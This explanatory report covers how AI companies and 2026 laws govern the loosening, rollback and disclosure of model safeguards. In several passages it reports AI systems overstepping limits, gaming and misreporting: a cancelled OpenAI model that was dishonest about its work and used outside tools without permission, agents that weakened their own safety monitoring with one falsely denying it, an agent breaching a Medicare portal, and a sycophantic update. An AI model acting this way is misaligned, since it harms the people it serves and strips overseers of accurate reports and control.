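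Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Elsewhere on the same page, it described the improvement as 60 percent fewer false positives. Part of the reduction comes from allowing vulnerability searches, which the old filter blocked on purpose. This change reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

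The new model is better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for what remains blocked. Even so, according to the system card, the filter makes fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, though it intervenes more readily than Opus 5's. This time Anthropic described its evidence. It attacked the safeguards itself, commissioned tests from two outside organisations and used automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and it reported no jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic has published more about testing its cyber filter than its biology filter, although it describes misuse in biology as potentially catastrophic.

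Commercial pressure favoured both changes. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

### Verified access for life scientists

Professional researchers gained little from the August update, because Anthropic could not allow their virology requests without allowing everyone's. It decided to check who was asking. In August, *Claude accelerates protein design* called an access programme for scientists one of Anthropic's highest priorities. By 1 September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members could use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, with biology safeguards designed for professional research. All its other safeguards remained in place.

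The difference can be large for some work. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories found that, across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a usual rate of 10 to 15 percent. If a scientist had access only to Fable 5.1, the same request would have gone to an Opus model.

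At first, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so most foreign laboratories had to wait. On 9 November, Anthropic invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply through a recently expanded programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Independent researchers may still find it hard to qualify, since Anthropic describes this route as one for organisations. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which could be awkward for a laboratory with confidential results.

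Anthropic can verify who a researcher is, but not what they intend. On 10 September, it published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, as the physician Gounder (2026) describes in *Anthropic report*. A genuine scientist may be best able to turn an answer into a weapon, so Anthropic has to keep monitoring researchers after approving them.

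The misuse described in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. Sending a dangerous question to Opus instead of Fable therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it, and the reduction shrinks as Opus improves. In November, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent on Anthropic's protein-design test with its safeguards off; Mythos 5.1 had scored 79.1 percent. Opus 5.5 has its own safeguards in public use, but Anthropic has to rely on them more as the capability gap between Opus and Fable narrows.

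## Who may lower a safeguard under company safety frameworks

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter on its own authority. OpenAI had likewise acted alone when it launched and then withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Companies rarely name the person or committee behind such a decision. The closest thing to a public rule is a company's safety framework, which sets out which safeguards severe risks require and who approves them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each published one, partly to comply with new laws. All four frameworks deal mainly with launching a new model and contain much less on changing its safeguards afterwards.

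### Who decides at each company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's chain of command in the most detail. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews a model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without waiting for the group. The board can reverse the decision. The group can warn against lowering a safeguard but can't prevent it. The testers whose doubts OpenAI overruled in April 2025 were in much the same position.

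Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, staff draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models and the protections in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and decide on any development or release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. The policy mentions no power to reverse the decision, though a board can normally overrule its chief executive.

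At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a release. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't specify whether this function is a committee or an executive, or who could overrule it. Version 3.1, published in April, added a section on governance, but the section is a short paragraph stating that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk calls the new version an improvement overall but finds that section thin, and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

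xAI (2026) covers governance in two sentences and names no decision-maker. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents. If keeping a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise a risk, the company may temporarily shut it down, but xAI does not specify whether a risk owner can order that.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
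| Who proposes | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, through a Risk Report | Not named | Not named |
| Who approves | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" | Not named |
| Who can overrule | The board | Not stated, but the board and Trust must approve some reports | Not named | Not named |
| What the company promises to publish | Test results and reasons for major launches | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months | No regular report | No regular report |
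| Ordinary updates to behaviour | Only if they affect severe risks | Only if they affect catastrophic risks | Mainly if the model becomes more capable | An update may prompt a small evaluation |

Anthropic's publication rule is the only one of the four that deals directly with changes to a safeguard. Once Anthropic has described a protection in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. But the rule would let Anthropic loosen a filter and explain it several months later. For example, contractor platforms ran without biology classifiers until April 2026, and the public learned of this in August.

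In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document lists who may propose changes to it, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and senior executives. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. For decisions about releasing models, the document refers to the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls its foundation.

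### Whether a routine update counts

The frameworks cover severe risks, so most updates to a chatbot's behaviour fall outside them. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause it: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI published these rules on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The rules didn't cover that update, because flattery isn't one of the tracked abilities. OpenAI's newer legal document has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must arise from a single incident, so harm spread over thousands of separate conversations would still not qualify.

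OpenAI's older framework covers an update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable. It also covers a change in how the company offers the model, if the existing safety reports no longer apply. Removing a biology filter altogether would presumably count as such a change, but it is less clear whether narrowing one slightly would. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

Google DeepMind fully reassesses an updated model only if the model has become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier judgment that its risks were acceptable. An update that only made the model refuse less would not meet that test. But if a model has reached one of the company's critical danger levels, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable, and submit material changes to the governance function. Loosening an important filter on such a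 model should therefore lead to a review, provided someone recognises that the safety case depends on the filter.

Anthropic's minimum standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons is that their classifiers be at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. Fable 5's original biology filter blocked nearly everything, so Anthropic could loosen it considerably in August 2026 and still meet that standard. Without a published miss rate, outsiders can't check whether the new filter meets it.

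xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards, along with safety training and filters. That is sensible after the two Grok episodes of 2025, both of which involved bad instructions. But xAI has no rule in its framework about who may edit a prompt, and it reserves the right to change its listed safeguards "to make additional improvements". Its four main areas of risk are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the sexualised images that Grok's editor produced would probably fall outside them too.

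### OpenAI's rule for careless rivals

A strict company may find that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with hardly any protection. OpenAI prepared for this in its 2025 framework. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must meet three conditions:

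- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but that it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival already had a similar one.

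OpenAI's first condition depends on how readily dangerous users would switch to a rival's model. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT for help with something dangerous, and its filter lets 1 percent of them through. A rival offers an equally capable model with no filter. If everyone ChatGPT blocks goes to the rival, all 1,000 get help, and OpenAI could let 30 percent through without changing the total. But if half of the blocked users give up, 505 people get help under the strict filter and 650 under the loose one. OpenAI would have to make its own estimate of how many would switch, at a time when it had a commercial reason to want a high number.

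The third condition prevents two companies with this rule from taking turns undercutting each other, because each has to stay stricter than the rival it cites. But one reckless developer could still lead all such companies to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the broader criticism that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This vagueness also makes the adjustment rule harder to monitor, since outsiders can't easily tell when a company has lowered a requirement it never stated precisely.

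Google DeepMind allows itself similar discretion with fewer conditions. In an ordinary risk assessment, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, and it doesn't promise to announce when this has changed its decision. Anthropic sets stricter conditions. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, it must discuss their models and protections in its Risk Report. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, which they don't have to do for an ordinary one. xAI has no equivalent rule.

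### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, stated that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call that version the policy's most significant update yet.

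Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't promise to do the latter if other companies don't. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

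Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay, which apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross that threshold, for example, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

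The two promises do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has several close rivals and at least one is careless. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. The best-known advocate of the change is Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments. He thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers public goals. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of these goals and grades itself on them.

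Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone could leave the field to less careful companies. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and people valued the promise because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it hurt the business. The revision also shows how easily a company can undo its own rules. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. So the people whom a pause would restrain can propose removing it, and the Trust cannot veto the change. Anthropic does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so critics may have no chance to object beforehand.

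The revision did strengthen some outside checks. Anthropic now has to publish regular Risk Reports, and under rules in force since April, the Trust can demand an external review of them and must approve the reviewers. An external reviewer can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public but can't stop a release.

### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, a decision explained by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor but had become worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes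 using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The two faults make each other worse. If a model deletes the wrong files and reports it, the user can restore them from a backup, but if it conceals the deletion, the user may not find out until the backup is gone. Jain told the Journal that OpenAI has to balance keeping a model within its task against having it persist when it meets an obstacle. Training a model to persist more may well also teach it to ignore obstacles that exist for a reason, such as a missing permission.

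After its sycophantic update of 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. It apparently kept that promise when it held off on releasing a new model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI did not explain what standard the model had missed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, welcomed the decision but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

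Cancelling the launch was much easier than withdrawing a model in use, and OpenAI's customers already had a good alternative. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month.

Under the first section's rule, with the same figures of 100 units of daily harm and 10 of daily benefit, the company should hold the model back before launch if the chance that it is harmful is above 10 percent. If the model is already in use and a fix is ten days away, a one-off disruption of 60 units raises the threshold to 16 percent, and a disruption of 200 units raises it to 30 percent.

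Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or his delegate had the final say on the launch. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the framework gives her no veto, so the cancellation doesn't show that the safety staff could have stopped a launch that Altman wanted. Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but argues that a private company should not decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that such choices need independent oversight.

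### One person to tighten, several to loosen

A common proposal lets one person on duty tighten a safeguard or roll back an update at once, but requires several approvals to loosen a safeguard. Loosening has the stricter rule because a mistake may do irreversible harm, whereas mistakenly tightening a safeguard usually inconveniences users for a few hours.

None of the four companies' frameworks includes this rule. OpenAI's comes closest. Its security requirements for dangerous models call for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure and for procedures to restore the previous state. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a classifier or a system prompt counts as critical infrastructure.

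Extra approvals help less than they seem to, because reviewers often rely on the same test results. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of bad proposals to loosen a safeguard. If three reviewers judge independently, all of them will miss the same bad proposal less than 3 percent of the time. But suppose one bad proposal in ten has a fault that no test measures, so every reviewer misses it, and each reviewer still misses 30 percent of the rest. Three reviewers together will then miss about 12 percent of bad proposals, and adding more reviewers cannot bring that below 10 percent. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so more people reading the same results might well have approved the update too. A second approval helps more if it comes from someone with different evidence, such as one of the people who had tried the model by hand.

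The approvals also have to bind AI systems. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. Software that blocks a change until named people approve it would be safer than a written policy that an agent might misread.

The proposal's main weakness is that it treats rolling back as a form of tightening, when an older version can be less safe. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 followed a code update that brought back discarded instructions. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored a version that was still sycophantic, though less so. If an engineer at Anthropic had responded to programmers' complaints in July 2026 by restoring Fable's previous cybersecurity classifier, the technique that Amazon had reported would have worked again. Once a company has announced a repair, attackers also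 know that the old version has a vulnerability worth looking for.

Suppose an alarm suggests that a new version has a fault causing 10 units of harm a day, and such alarms are right 80 percent of the time. Rolling back then prevents 8 units of harm a day on average. If the old version has a vulnerability that causes 4 units a day, restoring it is still worthwhile. If the vulnerability causes 12, restoring the old version does more harm than keeping the new one, even if the alarm is certainly right. The person on duty when the alarm goes off is unlikely to know which case applies unless someone has worked it out beforehand.

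A better rule lets the person on duty restore only versions that several colleagues have already approved as safe to restore. Before each release, the company would run its current safety tests on the version being replaced, since older tests may have missed faults the company now knows about. It would withdraw approval from a version whenever someone found a serious flaw in it. If no approved version remained, the person on duty could still switch off the affected feature or send its requests to a fallback model.

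Even a change that really does tighten a safeguard can do harm. For example, a filter that suddenly blocks all talk of suicide also blocks people looking for help. A second group should therefore review any emergency restriction soon afterwards, perhaps within a day. Letting the restriction expire automatically would loosen the safeguard again without anyone having approved it.

### Decisions that nobody clearly holds

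OpenAI's framework doesn't specify who may act alone in an emergency. The Safety Advisory Group can process an urgent report quickly, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership, but the framework doesn't cover what happens if they are asleep. In the newer document, OpenAI mentions response teams that can contain an incident under an internal plan, without specifying whether they may withdraw a model. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it was giving less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuously testing its models against attack. Drills can reveal that nobody on the night shift believes they have the authority to act. The framework also doesn't assign anyone to decide what to do about a model that is merely bad for its users, as the sycophantic GPT-4o was.

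Anthropic's framework doesn't fully specify who decides on safeguard changes between Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions about deploying models, but it isn't clear whether these include replacing a classifier, or who could restore the old classifier if the new one missed too much. Google DeepMind may have settled these questions internally, but it doesn't identify its governance function, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a release are also the ones who want it.

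xAI's gaps are the widest. Its framework doesn't assign anyone to approve a release, change a system prompt or order a shutdown. A shutdown is supposed to last until the company has "developed a more targeted response", and xAI hasn't specified who decides that the response is good enough to switch the system back on.

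## What the law requires companies to disclose and who can order a withdrawal

Companies publish their safety frameworks partly because the law now requires it. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which copies much of it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. All three laws require companies to report certain serious incidents to a government office, but none requires them to report a rollback just because it happened. Only the EU law lets officials order a company to withdraw a model for safety reasons.

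| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for new models, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
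| Changes to a safety framework | Publish within 30 days, with reasons | The same | Send to the regulator within five business days, and publish a summary where necessary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | None | None on safety grounds | Yes |

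### California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, including any later retraining. The heaviest duties, and all the penalties, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

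- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

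A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

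The public will learn little from these reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that loosens a filter in breach of its framework can face a penalty. But the company writes the framework and can lower the standard first, then publish its reasons within 30 days of that change. The law doesn't require a company to report breaches of its framework to the state. Officials would have to learn of them from the company's publications or from an employee, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation in some circumstances.

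Before releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A separate classifier is arguably not part of the model, so a developer could replace one without publishing anything.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The law gives no official the power to suspend a model, order a rollback or block a launch.

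### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act into line with California's law.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same four kinds of incident but allows only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

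From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with that office. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its safeguards. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the office's costs. New York couldn't use this rule to remove a model that had become dangerous if its developer had filed properly.

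The office may write rules that require further reporting where this would help safety and transparency, so it could probably require companies to report safety-related rollbacks without a new law.

### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

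The exact deadlines for reporting incidents come from a code of practice, which companies can sign as one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, or suspects it with reasonable likelihood.

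In its first report, the company describes the harm, the chain of events and what it has done in response, so a rollback would appear there. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that analyzes the cause.

The code has a separate rule for changes to models. A company gives the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. If a deliberate change would undermine it, the company must update the report before releasing the change. The code also counts versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, which makes it harder to argue that the rule doesn't cover classifiers. Companies have to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

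Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request a provider to meet its legal obligations, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider with annual turnover of $20 billion that ignores the request risks a fine of up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation in California.

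The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. This process would give a company more time to respond than Anthropic had in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

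The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members that the AI Office's full powers to investigate and enforce had begun on 2 August 2026 as planned.

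The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising chatbots built by the same company as their underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office*. This matters because many safeguards, including filters and system prompts, are part of the product rather than the model's weights.

### Whether Congress will override the states

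In December 2025, President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that states were increasingly regulating it while Congress had stalled.

Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to replace the state laws. A House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would permanently override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* points out that if a court struck down the bill's federal transparency duties, its ban on state rules would survive, and companies would be bound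 by neither.

A Senate draft from September goes furthest. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of these proposals appears to have become law, so SB 53 remains in force and New York's act is due to start on schedule.

### What EU consumers can do when a service changes

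An older rule, Article 19 of the EU's Directive 2019/770, protects consumers when a company changes a digital service they receive over a period of time. It has applied since January 2022. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service up to its legal and contractual standard, the company may make it only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. The company must also tell the customer clearly and charge nothing extra.

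If the change makes the service worse for the customer in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer then has 30 days to leave without charge. Someone who has paid €240 for a year and leaves after three months would get €180 back. The right to leave does not apply if the company lets the customer keep the old version at no extra cost.

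OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, without notice, is the most obvious test of the directive. A paying customer in Paris could argue that losing a chosen model was more than a minor harm. OpenAI could reply that GPT-5 was better. The directive calls for an objective assessment of a service's quality and main features, so a customer's affection for a particular model may count for little. The answer might also depend on how OpenAI had described the subscription. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to paying users within days, which largely removed the reason to bring such a claim.

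Article 19 arguably wouldn't apply to a rollback that repairs a fault, because the rollback returns the service to the standard the customer was promised. The article also protects customers more against stricter safeguards, which can block a programmer's harmless requests, than against looser ones, which usually take nothing from the customer even if they increase the risk to everyone else.

### Three events under these laws

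The table shows how the laws on AI models would apply to three kinds of event if each happened now. From January, the entries for New York will match California's, except that New York's deadline will be shorter.

| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback of a sycophantic update | Not reportable | Reportable only if the company learns of serious harm: 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
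| Loosening of a biology filter | Not reportable | An updated model report to the AI Office before release, if the change materially affects the risk |
| An agent's breach of an outside computer system | Reportable within 15 days only in extreme cases | Reportable within 5 days if the breach is serious |

None of these laws was in force when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Even the AI Act would not have helped soon afterwards, because it gives models already on sale in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT before that deadline.

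A similar rollback today would still fall outside SB 53, because flattering people is not one of the three kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. The EU code is broader and covers serious harm to a single person's mental health. If a company withdrew a sycophantic update on 29 April and learned from a newspaper on 20 May that a user was probably hospitalised because of it, the company would have to report this to the AI Office by 4 June. Even if the update had misled many users, the company would not have to report it if nobody connected it to a particular injury.

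Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter on 7 August 2026, when SB 53 was in force and the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for five days. Nobody had reported any harm, so there was no incident. Anthropic had to update its model report if the new filter materially weakened its case that Fable's risks were acceptable. The unpublished miss rate would largely settle whether it did. The AI Office can demand the evidence, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

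The third event happened in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

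SB 53 was in force, but a data breach that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident unless it falls under the deception rule. Even a breach far larger than this one could fall outside the definition. If an agent broke into a hospital's records and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, the damage would still be below the $1 billion threshold.

The EU code fits better because it expressly covers cyberattacks. If OpenAI had recognised the breach on 15 June and judged it serious, its report would have been due on 20 June. However, the effects may have been too small to count as serious, and the duty depends on when the company released the model and whether it was on sale in the EU. It also isn't clear that the AI Office expects reports about harm on another continent. The AI Office couldn't have fined anyone for a late report until August.

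In any case, the report would have gone to Brussels. None of the three laws requires an AI company to tell a system's owner that the company's agent has broken into it. Data protection laws usually put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, but that organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and here the AI company may be the only one that knows.

### Why a rollback can go unreported

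Laws impose duties on AI companies when they release a model or when serious harm occurs. A rollback usually meets neither condition, even though the company has found a fault bad enough to withdraw an update. The version it restores isn't new, and it often acts before anyone can prove an injury. OpenAI's o4-mini rollback in June 2025 is typical. The company described it in one sentence, and today's laws would not require it to say more.

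So regulators will hear about some of the faults that companies failed to catch in time, but not about those they caught. The caught faults would be more useful for prevention, because they show what each test misses, and there are probably many more of them. The EU code asks companies to report patterns of near misses, but only as part of a report on an incident that has already happened.

Regulators of other products have dealt with this by requiring companies to report repairs. In the United States, a company that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a risk to health must generally report it to the Food and Drug Administration within 10 working days, even if nobody has been hurt. If the company decides that a repair doesn't need reporting, it must keep a record of why. An equivalent rule for AI would cover the sycophancy rollback, the o4-mini rollback and xAI's removal of Grok's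 faulty instructions. It wouldn't cover the loosened biology filter, because Anthropic made that change to help users, so loosening a safeguard would need a separate rule.

A legal duty limited to restoring earlier versions would not cover every repair. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, for example, xAI published a new system prompt instead of restoring an old one. A company could also avoid the duty by calling every repair an update.

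### What OpenAI disclosed voluntarily

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Probably few of them met the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53, so OpenAI disclosed many more cases than the law requires. But it took much longer than the law allows for critical safety incidents. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and some became public four or five months later.

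Voluntary publication also lets the company choose which cases to disclose. Readers can't tell whether the nineteen cases OpenAI published are nearly all of its serious ones or a small sample. They can't compare that number with a rival's either, because a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. ABC News (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of the agents then falsely denied it. That comes close to California's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying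 explanation. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has risen, and if it decides that it hasn't, the state may never receive a report that would let it dispute that decision.

OpenAI's most detailed disclosure remains its account of the sycophantic update, published within days of the rollback. No current law would have required it to tell the public nearly as much, but millions of people had already seen the fault, so OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent. The public could not see the Medicare breach, and even the Australian government did not learn of it for three months.

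### OpenAI's promise to announce small changes

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, and it has often announced small changes since. It noted a change to GPT-4o's instructions for making images on 12 May 2025, and in March 2026 it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe".

OpenAI did less well with its reasoning models' thinking time, which ChatGPT users could set to one of several levels. On 10 January 2026, it lowered the Standard and Light levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. It also lowered the Extended level by mistake. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended on 4 February.

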